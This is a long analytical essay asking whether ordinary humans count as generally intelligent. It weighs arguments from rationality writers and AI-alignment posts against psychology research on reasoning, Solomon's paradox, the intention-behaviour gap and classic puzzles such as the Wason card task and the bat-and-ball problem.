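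Constantin's title is about people who are not concentrating. She caught the four-horned unicorns as soon as she tried, so she had the capacity to notice such errors but didn't always use it. However, she also reports that a few acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. Their failure is evidence about capacity, but she doesn't say how many people she asked or how hard they tried.

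Hanson's best evidence comes from exam questions that a student who understands the concepts will answer one way and a student who goes by what sounds right will answer another. A physics teacher could do the same by asking whether a heavy ball falls faster than a light one. Hanson says that most of his students usually get these questions wrong. He gives no figures, but the result is discouraging because the median university student is probably better at exams than the median adult. However, it shows only that most of the students had not understood that particular course. A reader of Constantin's essay suggested that people "wing it" in technical subjects because a deep understanding would take more effort than it is worth to them, and that they may be right about this.

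Constantin had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority couldn't do a simple maths problem. She explained under the essay that many had advanced degrees in biology, and that most failed even when she only asked which of two probabilities was bigger. She had also taught schoolteachers who were witty but couldn't add fractions. She regards arithmetic and the ability to follow a chain of argument as central to what separates humans from nearly all other mammals.

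The same reader replied that most people treat maths as a separate skill, used only in maths lessons, so someone may be bad at it and still reason well informally. That seems right about fractions. The dispatcher had to compare several drivers, a sofa and a deadline, which didn't require adding two-thirds to three-quarters. Probability is more worrying, since people constantly need to judge which of two things is more likely. Constantin's stories do support the narrower conclusion that we learn little from pleasant conversation about how well someone reasons. Some readers insisted that they could tell within minutes, and Constantin conceded that they might ask more probing questions than she did.

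### What changed when models began to reason

Machine learning models can now reason explicitly, which Constantin thought in 2019 was generally beyond them. The leading models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they have settled open questions in mathematics. Her point that passable prose doesn't require reasoning still holds, because GPT-2 wrote such prose without it. But concentration no longer separates people from machines, and careful reading no longer reveals machine-written text as she hoped it would. Hanson predicted that machines would imitate poor student essays and that schools would struggle to stop students using them, but schools now have to worry about good machine-written essays as well.

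The newer models also make it harder to distinguish sharply between babbling and understanding. Like GPT-2, they first learned to predict the next word, and further training enabled them to solve hard problems. Hanson had allowed that deep knowledge could itself be described as very high-order correlation. A student who has learned only which words go together may therefore be at an early stage of understanding the subject.

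### The claim that nearly everyone has the same general ability

The most direct reply to the sceptics came in a 2023 post about the dangers of advanced AI, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. It argues that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. When a reader asked whether any humans have it, the author answered that nearly all do.

Part of the argument is a version of the Turing-machine defence that Hassabis and Musk gave, and it has the same weaknesses. The author says people can in principle model anything, because when something becomes too complicated they group its parts and think about the groups. For example, they think of a series of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market.

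The author's second, more useful requirement is that a general intelligence must be able to plan with a new idea as soon as it has the idea, without a long period of trial and error. In the author's example, someone who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses hears the rules again and has an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. The author expects her to win easily because she can see from the rules that the centre square is worth taking, without playing hundreds of games in her head. An animal, on this account, finds out about a new fruit by eating it. Almost any adult would pass the noughts-and-crosses test, so it supports the claim about ordinary people much better than Turing does, although a board with nine squares is a very small problem.

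The author doesn't think that people behave like general intelligences all day. A general intelligence can be held back by having little working memory, seldom using its general reasoning, giving way to instinct, or lacking skill in directing its thoughts. The author also says that individual humans are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating, which is nearly Constantin's title. The remark that people lack "full write-access" to their instincts describes the same thing as Salamon's unease on the glass floor. The two sides largely agree about what people do, but the sceptics take it as a sign that the ability is barely there, while the author thinks it is there and something is getting in its way.

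One reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objected that if instinct can override reason, that counts as evidence against human generality. The author attributes the override to the wider mind, not to the general intelligence inside it. The post illustrates this with an AI that can rewrite its own thinking in any way, and a second AI that deletes the first one's ability to program in Python whenever the first tries to create it. The combined system is less general, even though the first AI is fully general on its own.

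That is a reasonable way to describe a mechanism, but AGI definitions apply to whole systems, and an employer who needed some Python would be no better off. For people, the important question is how completely instinct overrides reasoning. Salamon thinks she could train herself to feel safe by walking across the glass floor often enough, and the 2023 post mentions people who lose a phobia through exposure therapy. Instinct seems to slow human reasoning and often overrides it, but it doesn't permanently remove any of it.

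### How anyone could know

The reader who had asked about humans then asked whether the author knew that humans were generally intelligent by introspecting and assuming that other people's minds were similar. The author said that this was more or less right, but also cited the argument from Turing and the fact that nobody has yet found anything that humans can't model. The author saw nothing wrong with generalising from one mind to others, and the reader agreed.

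This is the weakest step for the median human. Someone who writes long essays about abstract reasoning for pleasure isn't typical, and introspection can't show how other people differ. The reader would have relied on science instead, because people learned to do it despite having evolved for very different tasks. Science is much better evidence that some humans have a general ability, but few people do original science, and the author accepted in the same exchange that most humans couldn't make great discoveries.

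One commenter on Salamon's essay argued that geniuses can't be completely unrepresentative of humanity, because they belong to the same species and have the same "mind design". This makes it likely that ordinary people have the same basic machinery as scientists, but it doesn't show that they have enough of it. One reader of the 2023 post claimed that conscious thought can reliably follow only tens of steps. If one person can manage thirty steps and another can manage fifty, they may have identical machinery, yet only the second can reliably solve a problem that takes forty.

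Another problem with the claim that humans can model everything is that we might not notice what we can't model. The author replies that we would, because if human understanding had hard limits, we should sometimes see animals such as octopuses succeed by methods that made no sense to us however long we studied them. A participant called cfoster0 responded that animals and the universe did once make no sense to people, who came to understand them by pooling their work over many generations through language and culture. That history is good evidence about what humanity can eventually understand, but much weaker evidence about what one adult can work out alone in a short time.

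Another reader complained that the post relied on other blog posts, which relied on still others. Even if each claim were 90% likely, a chain of ten would probably contain a mistake. (If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.) The author answered that the model rested on plenty of evidence about human thinking, but admitted to not having kept a list of studies. The sceptics' evidence is no better, since it consists of one guess, a sample of five strangers and some memories of teaching.

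The author was also much stricter with machines than with people. The post says that the language models of 2023 were less creative than even a median human because they had produced no scientific breakthroughs or business ideas that upended the economy, but the median human hasn't produced any either. The author gave people the benefit of the doubt because the author assumed that their minds resembled the author's own.

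### Threshold or matter of degree

One clear case of general reasoning is enough to show that someone has general intelligence if it is all or nothing, but if it comes in degrees, we have to ask how much they have. cfoster0 took the second view and used the Turing comparison to argue against the author. Even some very simple systems are Turing-complete, and this doesn't make them good at anything in particular. Generality may be similar, and many animals may have passed the threshold long ago. If so, passing it would be no great distinction, and most of a mind's ability would come from what it had learned since.

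Another reader tried to treat general intelligence as all or nothing and couldn't settle on an answer. Sometimes it seemed that humans didn't have it, and sometimes that most animals and language models did. This is a serious difficulty for the binary view. People fail if general intelligence means being able to understand anything in practice, but a chimpanzee might pass if it only means being able to use a new idea at all.

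A third reader suggested how a gradual change could look like a threshold. Take a sum in which each term is $r$ times the one before:

$$a + ar + ar^2 + ar^3 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

The total is $2a$ when $r$ is 0.5, $5a$ at 0.8 and $10a$ at 0.9, and it grows without limit at 1. The reader had AI in mind, but the same idea could apply to a person if $r$ stood for how reliably one useful thought leads to another. Someone at 0.9 would then get five times as far as someone at 0.5, with less than twice the reliability. This is only an analogy, but it would explain why people with quite similar minds achieve such different things.

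The degree view fits the rest of the evidence better. People differ in how long a chain of reasoning they can follow and in how new a problem can be before they get stuck, and nobody in the 2023 exchange identified a point on either scale where general intelligence begins. The degree view also makes the disagreement easier to test. One participant proposed testing how well language models cope with the unfamiliar, using newly invented games and puzzles or new problems from mathematical olympiads. Models have since solved new olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. Most adults couldn't solve one, and the participant noted that even mathematics undergraduates aren't generally good at them. We would learn very little about the median human from an olympiad, because someone who had never learned to write a proof would get the same score as someone who couldn't think. A newly invented game with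 simple rules would be a fairer test for people without mathematical training.

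## The objection that people do not apply their intelligence to their own lives

Even if the median adult turned out to be good at newly invented games, a critic could object that people do not use this ability in the parts of life that matter most to them. Someone who can master an unfamiliar game in an evening, for example, may spend ten years in a job she dislikes without looking for another. The objection has no single author, and people hold it in a weak form and a strong one.

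The weak form of the objection is that people can reason but seldom apply their reasoning to their own goals, relationships, politics or work. This is compatible with the median human being generally intelligent. The strong form is that the median human is not generally intelligent in the sense relevant to AGI, because debates about AGI concern agents that pursue goals effectively, and intelligence that a person never applies to her own goals isn't the kind those debates are about.

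### Choosing a course without checking the pay

*Humans are not automatically strategic* lists eight things that people don't do automatically when they have a goal. One of Salamon's examples is that many people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Suppose the dispatcher wants to earn more and, without comparing salaries, signs up for a two-year evening course in bookkeeping because a friend took it and the college is near her flat.

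Salamon would have her start by asking what she is trying to achieve, since the course that raises her income soonest may not raise it most in the long run. She would then decide how to tell whether she had succeeded, perhaps by earning £4,000 a year more within three years. She would get curious about what affects her chances, and find out what local bookkeepers earn and how earlier students have done. She would also try methods that don't come naturally to her, such as asking for a raise or applying to a bigger firm, and put most of her effort into whichever method worked best. She would check that she really wants the money and isn't just trying to get away from her manager. Finally, she would arrange her surroundings to keep herself motivated, for example by studying with a friend on fixed evenings.

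None of this is difficult, and the dispatcher did much the same for the school lunches. The case is awkward for her defenders because she has already shown the ability she failed to use.

Salamon argues that we remember our goal and then do something that feels associated with it. Bookkeeping feels like a step towards money. In the example that prompted her essay, an aspiring comedian watches years of old Garfield cartoons because they feel like a step towards comedy. Most courses of action are ineffective, so someone who doesn't search for a good one will probably end up with a poor one. Abstract reasoning can correct this, but only through "rare and costly conscious overrides". The weak form of the objection doesn't depend on her guess that only 5% of people could see the point of the steps she lists. It makes more sense if that guess is too low, because people can't neglect an ability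 they don't have.

Different people probably neglect deliberate reasoning in different parts of their lives. According to one version of the weak form, from 2023, some people don't apply it to their relationships, and keep playing the part that others expect of them. Some plan political campaigns or company strategy by mood and reflex, without considering what will happen. Others don't apply it to the field they work in. The same version also includes people who follow moral rules without weighing consequences, which seems unfair, because plenty of philosophers have reasoned their way to rules.

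### Being able to reason and being inclined to

Keith Stanovich's distinction between reasoning ability and knowing when to use it is the closest thing in psychology to the weak form. *Why Smart People Do Stupid Things*, in University of Toronto Magazine, describes his division of the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind does the slow, logical work that intelligence tests measure. The reflective mind determines whether a person accepts the fast response or starts the slow work, and it varies with traits such as open-mindedness and tolerance of ambiguity. Someone can have an excellent algorithmic mind but benefit little from it because she rarely uses it. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich calls this "dysrationalia", the inability to think and behave rationally despite having adequate intelligence.

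The magazine illustrates this with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out if someone tells them to consider all the possibilities. That small hint doesn't contain the answer, which suggests that they had the capacity all along.

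If ability and inclination are separate, intelligence tests should be poor at predicting how rationally people think. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rationality as acting to achieve one's life goals by the best means possible. They report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on many tasks that test reasoning about probability and evidence. Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, was virtually unrelated to intelligence among university students. If that holds for everyone else, more intelligent people aren't much fairer to political views they oppose.

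Later estimates are higher. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people a battery of tests and statistically extracted what the rationality tests had in common, which removes much of the random error in any one test. This common factor correlated .54 with general intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak had already built a 20-part rationality test, and Ritchie (2017), in a review of their book *The Rationality Quotient*, pointed out that its total score correlated .695 with a short set of tests much like those in an IQ test. Ritchie thought this refuted the claim that intelligence tests "ignore" rationality.

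If scores for intelligence and rationality are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the proportion of people above the median on intelligence who are below the median on rationality is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Measure of rational thinking | Correlation with intelligence | Share of the more intelligent half who are in the less rational half |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no relation | 0 | 50% |
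| Single tasks, lowest typical figure | .20 | 44% |
| Single tasks, highest typical figure | .35 | 39% |
| Common factor behind several tests | .54 | 32% |
| Full test with 20 parts | .695 | 26% |

According to the magazine, a person with dysrationalia is almost as likely to be above average in intelligence as below it. That is about right for the weakest single tasks but not for the full test. Even on the full test, about a quarter of the more intelligent half reason worse than most people, so Ritchie is right to allow that smart people can do stupid things.

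Neither side's figures settle the objection. A correlation describes how people differ from one another, so it would not reveal neglect that everybody shared equally. The rationality tests also consist of set problems, and someone who avoids a fallacy about a fictional bank teller may never have thought carefully about her pension. Results from outside the laboratory are more relevant. Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were worse at decision-making tasks reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. So the tests seem to measure something that matters in ordinary life and that intelligence tests miss, though nobody has shown that it is the habit of thinking about one's own goals.

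### Reasoning about a friend's problem and one's own

A more direct test is to give people the same problem twice, once as their own and once as somebody else's. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named the effect they expected after the biblical king, who gave others wise advice but managed his own affairs badly.

In their first experiment, a computer randomly assigned 104 University of Michigan students, all in relationships, to two equal groups. One group imagined their own partner confessing to sex with a close friend, and the other imagined this happening to their best friend. The students then answered questions about how the relationship might develop. Grossmann and Kross scored the answers for what psychologists call wise reasoning, which here meant recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise, considering other people's perspectives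 and seeing several possible outcomes. Students who thought about a friend scored much higher. A randomly chosen student from that group would outscore one from the other group about 79% of the time.

The second experiment tested a remedy. Another 120 students imagined the same confession. Some thought about it using "I" and "me", while others used names and the third person. A student in the second group would ask herself why *she* was feeling this way. Students who thought about their own problem in the third person scored about as high as those who thought about a friend's.

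This is good evidence for the weak form. Changing a pronoun doesn't teach anyone anything about relationships, so if it improves someone's reasoning about her own life, she must already have been able to reason that well.

The scoring is open to question. One item has participants rate how important it is to have more information about the circumstances, and people know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so a higher rating may be accurate without being wiser. It is also unclear why someone should look for a compromise with a partner who has slept with her friend. In the pronoun experiment, students who called themselves "I" knew exactly as much as those who used their own names, so it avoids the first problem but not the second.

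Students are not typical adults, but the third experiment used 469 Americans recruited online, some aged 20 to 40 and the others 60 to 80. The story this time was about betrayal by a friend or relative. The gap was smaller but still there. Thinking in the third person reduced it but may not have removed it. The older people were no wiser about their own problems than the younger ones.

Practice might help people reason better about their own lives. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 555 Canadian and American adults to test whether reflecting on their own experiences in the third person would make people wiser about their conflicts. In *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023) report that people who trained this way reasoned better than those who wrote in the first person.

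Other researchers have repeated the comparison using real conflicts. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (Huynh, Oakes and colleagues, 2017) asked people to recall a close relationship that was going badly, their own or a friend's, and rate from 1 to 5 how useful various wise strategies would be for resolving it. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) did the same with 399 people online. The most recent replication, *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026), compared Americans with Chinese participants.

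| People and year of publication | Own conflict | Friend's conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 undergraduates, 2017 | 3.70 | 3.99 | 0.29 |
| 356 American adults, 2017 | 3.79 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| 399 people online, 2022 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 0.23 |
| 239 Americans, 2026 | 3.58 | 3.74 | 0.16 |
| 230 Chinese, 2026 | 3.92 | 3.97 | 0.05 |
| 189 Americans, 2026 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 0.25 |
| 189 Chinese, 2026 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 0.03 |

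These differences are much smaller than the one Grossmann and Kross first found. In Huynh and colleagues' preregistered 2017 study of 356 adults, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The Chinese participants showed almost no difference, but this does not show that the paradox is a Western habit. When Cheng and colleagues tested in their first study whether the two countries differed in this respect, the result was well short of significance.

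Lin and colleagues combined 20 samples from six articles and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). With an effect that size, the person thinking about a friend would score higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This pattern often appears when small studies that find nothing go unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.32. Lin and colleagues had too few articles to check whether that happened here.

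So people probably reason a little worse about their own conflicts than about their friends'. This barely supports the weak form of the objection, and it falls far short of showing that people never apply their intelligence to themselves. In every row of the table, people rated wise strategies well above the middle of the scale for their own conflicts. But these ratings don't measure what people did about those conflicts, and it is much easier to rate a compromise as useful than to propose one.

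### From intention to action

Psychologists have measured how far people act on their intentions. In surveys, people's intentions predict about 28% of the variation in what they later do. But surveys can't show that the intention caused the behaviour, because someone who already runs every week will also intend to run next week. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments. In each, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of the other participants.

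The treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than about 75% of untreated people on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. In a later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, the same two researchers link this result to the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions.

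This result gives the strong form of the objection some support, since an agent that pursues goals effectively should do what it has decided to do, and people seem to manage about half of it. But the result also shows that decisions matter, because strengthening people's intentions would have changed nothing if they acted entirely out of habit. The experiments also dealt with intentions that somebody else had set out to strengthen, which may be weaker than those people form for themselves. And someone who fails to carry out a plan hasn't necessarily stopped thinking about it. She may have run out of money, caught flu, or decided on reflection that the plan was a bad one.

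### Letting other people do the thinking

One reply to the weak form is that people often do not need to reason about their own lives, because someone else has already done it. The dispatcher takes the tablets her doctor prescribes without reading the trials, and keeps her pension in the fund her employer chose. If the doctor and the employer know more than she does, she will get better results with much less effort than if she worked everything out herself.

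The critics themselves recommend a good deal of imitation. Salamon suggests asking how people commonly achieve the goal. A May 2026 follow-up to her essay by chrislakin, about people who work on their own mental and emotional states, begins by recommending that they find someone like themselves who has solved the problem and copy what that person did. So imitation can be strategic. Even the dispatcher was reasonable to start with the friend who took the bookkeeping course, but her mistake was to stop there without asking what the friend earns now. If Solomon's paradox is real, she also has a reason to ask a friend for advice about her own quarrels, since the friend will probably think about them slightly better than she does.

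Relying on others works only if we choose them sensibly. chrislakin complains that people go to practitioners who don't track whether their clients' improvements last, and who therefore can't know whether their methods work. When the dispatcher repeated the radio caller's opinion about the bus lanes, she had no idea whether he knew anything about shops. She has better reason to trust her doctor, because other people have checked the doctor's training. A defender can therefore count delegation as intelligent when the person has some reason to trust her source, and people have at least a rough reason to trust their sources for much of what they believe.

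### What thinking costs

Thinking takes time and effort that could go elsewhere. A reader of the University of Toronto Magazine article objected to Stanovich's phrase "cognitive misers" on these grounds. We don't check the washing machine every three minutes to see whether it is still working. We make assumptions based on experience and attend to what is less safe to assume. The reader thought "cognitive priorities" was a better name for this.

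Thinking about a decision is worthwhile if $p \times G > C$, where $p$ is the chance that thinking will improve the decision, $G$ is the size of the improvement, and $C$ is the cost of thinking. Suppose the dispatcher values her free time at £15 an hour. An hour spent comparing brands of washing-up liquid would cost her £15 and might save her £3 a year, so she is right to buy her usual one. Three hours spent comparing salaries would cost her £45. If this has a one in twenty chance of leading her to a job that pays £2,000 a year more, the expected gain is £100 in the first year alone, so she should have made the comparison.

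The time and effort that thinking takes therefore excuse most everyday habits, including many that look foolish from outside, but not the example Salamon gave. They are also a good reason not to study political questions closely. The dispatcher's view of the bus lanes will almost certainly not change what the council does, so she would gain very little from an evening studying the traffic figures. If she doesn't study them, that may be bad for the town, since everyone else is in the same position, but it isn't evidence that she is bad at pursuing her goals.

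However, she can't know $p$ or $G$ without doing some thinking first, so people need an easy way to notice which decisions deserve more attention. At work, deadlines and complaints provide one. She pays attention to a van full of school lunches because someone will ring at noon to ask where they are, but nobody asks whether she has compared salaries. This may explain much of the difference between how she treats her firm's problems and her own.

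### Goals that people don't mention

People may also be pursuing something other than the goal they state. chrislakin asks why someone who wants to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, and why someone who wants to get fit sticks to activities that are fun and sociable. chrislakin's best guess is that these people are "actually optimizing for other things" rather than for results. Someone who plays badminton with friends every Thursday for ten years without getting fit may have mainly wanted to play badminton with friends.

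The same reply applies to Stanovich's own worst mistake. He told the magazine that he once lost $30,000 on a house, probably by paying too much for it, after ignoring the standard advice to fall in love with four houses rather than one. A reader asked why this mattered if he liked the house and it sheltered his family well for a good part of a short life. If he wanted that particular house, the $30,000 may have been the cost of getting it.

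This reply can excuse anything, because however badly someone does, we can always name some goal that she achieved. An obvious way to tell a hidden goal from a failure is to see what she does when she learns the facts. If the Duolingo user finds out that the app alone won't teach her to hold a conversation and happily carries on, she probably wanted a pleasant quarter of an hour on the bus. If she is annoyed and looks for a tutor, she wanted to learn Chinese and had chosen badly. We could apply the same test to the dispatcher's course by showing her the salaries.

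One of Salamon's examples is harder to explain away. She notes that people spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without keeping track of which of their usual activities they enjoy. Here the supposed hidden goal, enjoyment, is already the stated one. Someone who has gone to the same pub quiz for years and comes home irritable every time isn't achieving that goal. Even if she goes for the company, she should notice whether she enjoys it.

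### People as experts on their own lives

Contrary to this objection, Andy Masley (2025) argues in *My "Are you presuming most people are stupid?" test* that most people are intelligent about their own lives and the areas where they work and spend their time, but weak on abstract ideas and distant events. Only half of Americans can name the three branches of government, but we can infer little from that about how they run a household. Masley dismisses any claim about society that implies most people are far more stupid than anyone he meets from day to day.

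This is nearly the opposite of the view that people reason well about set problems and badly about themselves, and it has some merit. People know a great deal about their own circumstances that an outside critic doesn't. The dispatcher knows which of her managers keeps promises and how tired she will be on a Tuesday evening. An outsider who thinks her choice is foolish may not know some of this.

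Masley's examples are mostly about what people know. He expects that the average person with an unhealthy diet could name the diet as part of the problem and draw up a decent meal plan. He also thinks that students who have a chatbot write their essays understand that they are giving up learning to save time. Both claims seem right, but they are compatible with the weak form of the objection, which is that people don't act on what they could easily work out. Someone who can write a good meal plan but doesn't follow it is a fair example. Masley himself says that the students make bad decisions.

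His test is also less useful here than it is against claims that other people are stupid. He compares a claim with the people he meets, who are busy with immediate practical problems, which nearly everyone agrees they handle well. A stranger watching the dispatcher for a week would see her reroute vans and manage her money, but wouldn't notice that she hadn't looked up salaries.

### Whether the strong form disqualifies scientists

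The strong form of the objection would be hard to defend if it excluded the people everyone regards as the best examples of human intelligence. Clever people do make a mess of their own lives. Grossmann and Kross mention Solomon Wachtler, an American chief judge whose opinions set standards for protecting people from violent spouses. He went to prison after pleading guilty to harassing a former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter. Ritchie opens with Isaac Newton's experiments in alchemy and Arthur Conan Doyle's investigations of spirits and fairies.

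Newton applied his intelligence to alchemy for years, at a time when nobody knew that it couldn't succeed, so he is a poor example of unapplied intelligence. Wachtler and Stanovich are better examples. Each was an expert in the kind of judgment he failed to exercise in his own life, and Stanovich even knew the rule he was breaking.

A supporter of the strong form could answer that a great scientist does apply her intelligence to a goal of her own, namely her research. She may forget to eat lunch and lose money on houses, but she has chosen a difficult aim and pursued it effectively for decades. But if one goal is enough, the dispatcher also meets the standard, because she once worked out how to get her mother a place in a decent care home, or how to pay off a loan two years early. Nearly every other adult meets it too, since nearly all adults have reasoned about something they wanted.

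We could make the strong form stricter by requiring a person to apply her intelligence to most of the important parts of her life. That would exclude many ordinary people, but it would also exclude the judge, perhaps the psychologist, and any physicist who never thinks about her marriage. However we set the standard, it doesn't separate the median human from the eminent one. People who use this argument against the dispatcher would have to apply the same standard to Einstein's home life before calling him generally intelligent.

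The premise about AGI is also doubtful. Debates about AGI concern agents that pursue goals effectively, but the agents needn't have chosen those goals themselves. Companies want to sell systems that carry out a customer's instructions, and many people who worry about AGI fear a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal someone carelessly gave it. The dispatcher was pursuing her employer's goal when she sorted out the lunches, and she did it effectively without being told how.

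The strong form of the objection is right that ability alone doesn't tell us what an agent will accomplish. Unused ability doesn't count on Legg and Hutter's measure, so a person loses something for each part of her life that she neglects, but she still scores for every problem she handles well. Unapplied intelligence is therefore a matter of degree, and the measure doesn't support the claim that someone who neglects parts of her life has no general intelligence.

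## Laboratory experiments on whether ordinary people reason

To say that people neglect their intelligence is to assume that they have it. Psychologists have tested this assumption for about sixty years, mostly with short puzzles that need hardly any knowledge, and ordinary people do badly on many of them. We can't tell from a wrong answer whether someone couldn't solve the puzzle or didn't make the effort. The most useful experiments therefore keep the same underlying puzzle and change one thing, such as the wording, the pay or whether people work alone or with others.

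### Two puzzles that most people get wrong

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced his card selection task in 1966. In a recent version, a friend who sometimes lies has a deck of cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. He says that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Four cards on the table show 3, 8, green and brown. The task is to turn over only the cards that could help show whether he is lying.

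His claim is false only if some card has an even number on one side and brown on the other. We need to turn over the 8, because it might be brown on the back, and the brown card, because it might have an even number on the back. We don't need to turn over the 3, because he said nothing about odd numbers. The green card can't disprove his claim either, though people are tempted to turn it over. An even number on the back would fit the claim, and an odd number would be irrelevant.

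Mercier and Sperber, in *Reasoning as a social competence*, put the usual success rate at about 10%. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 104 experiments with abstract rules like this one and found a success rate of 19%. That figure covers only people who gave one of the four standard answers, because many studies report only those. In one experiment whose full results the paper reproduces, 138 of the 351 participants chose some other combination and only 20 answered correctly, which is 9% of those who gave a standard answer and 6% of everyone. The most common mistakes were picking the equivalent of the 8 alone, or of the 8 and the green card.

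The second puzzle is about shopping. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes an explanation from Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick: $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. But a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat, and the two would cost $1.20. If the ball costs $b$ cents, the bat costs $b + 100$, so

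$$b + (b + 100) = 110, \qquad 2b = 10, \qquad b = 5.$$

Frederick made this the first item of his three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. The second asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. The third asks when a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day covers half a lake, if it covers the whole lake on day 48. The answer is day 47, though many people say 24.

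In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) reported the scores of 3,428 people. The table shows the results overall and for a few of his eleven groups.

| Group | None right | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 7% | 16% | 30% | 48% |
| Crowd at a Boston fireworks display | 24% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 31% | 33% | 23% | 14% |
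| University of Toledo | 64% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone | 33% | 28% | 23% | 17% |

The median participant got one question right. Most participants were American undergraduates whom Frederick paid $8 to fill in a 45-minute questionnaire, and many attended selective universities, so a representative sample of adults would probably have done worse. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved the bat-and-ball problem, and most of those samples also leaned towards students.

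So the median adult probably fails both puzzles, but Frederick has some evidence that arithmetic isn't what stops people. He also asked about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, where the banana costs 13 cents more. People do much better on this version, even though it requires the same working with harder numbers. There is no tempting answer, so they have to calculate. Those who answered 10 cents to the original puzzle also thought it was easy. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%.

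### When the rule is about drinking

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox, at the University of Florida, asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Suppose the four cards show a beer, a soft drink, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. The officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. This is logically the same as turning over the 8 and the brown card. Nautilus reports that 75% of Griggs and Cox's participants got it right.

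The result has held up well. In the 80 experiments with rules about what people may or must do, Ragni and colleagues found that 64% of the standard answers were correct. In a 2023 study, students in Nairobi did both versions in random order, and 57% solved the one about drinking but 14% solved the one about coloured cards. Many students therefore solved one problem and failed another with the same logical form.

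An obvious explanation is that people remember how bar checks work, and memory does seem to matter for some rules. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that versions about postage and about travelling to British cities by car or train had helped British participants, but neither helped Americans when Griggs and Cox tried them. But some rules about permission help even when they are unfamiliar. By the mid-1980s, according to Psychology in Action, many psychologists had concluded that people use something more abstract than particular memories but more concrete than formal logic. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested a general scheme for permission, in which anyone who wants to do one thing must first satisfy some condition. Leda Cosmides suggested that people are good at spotting cheats.

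This is only a partial defence of ordinary people. General intelligence is supposed to work on unfamiliar problems, and someone who could handle only rules she already knew would be like Alice with her memorised routes. A scheme that also covers new permissions is more like Beth's map, but it applies to only one kind of problem.

The two versions are also harder to compare because the tasks differ. The officer in the bar takes the rule as given and has to find people breaking it, while the player with the coloured cards has to find out whether the rule is true. People might do better in the bar version partly because what the experimenter wants is clearer.

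### Paying people a month's income

If people fail because they don't make an effort, enough money should fix that. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students, mostly from the University of Nairobi. Some could earn an ordinary laboratory bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, more than the median participant's monthly income.

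The problems included the bat and ball, a version of the widgets question with nurses, and both card tasks. Another was about breast cancer screening. One in a hundred women aged 40 has the disease, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Most people guess far too high. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance is 8 in 103, or about 8%. Each student answered one question of this kind stated in percentages and another stated in whole numbers of people, with a diagram.

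| Problem | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Change with the bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and nurses | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 points |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Screening, in numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Screening, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 points |

Students who could win the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question, so they believed the bonus was real and tried harder. Only the first change in the table is too large to be explained by chance, and even then about half the answers were wrong. For the abstract card task, the experiment was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 3 points.

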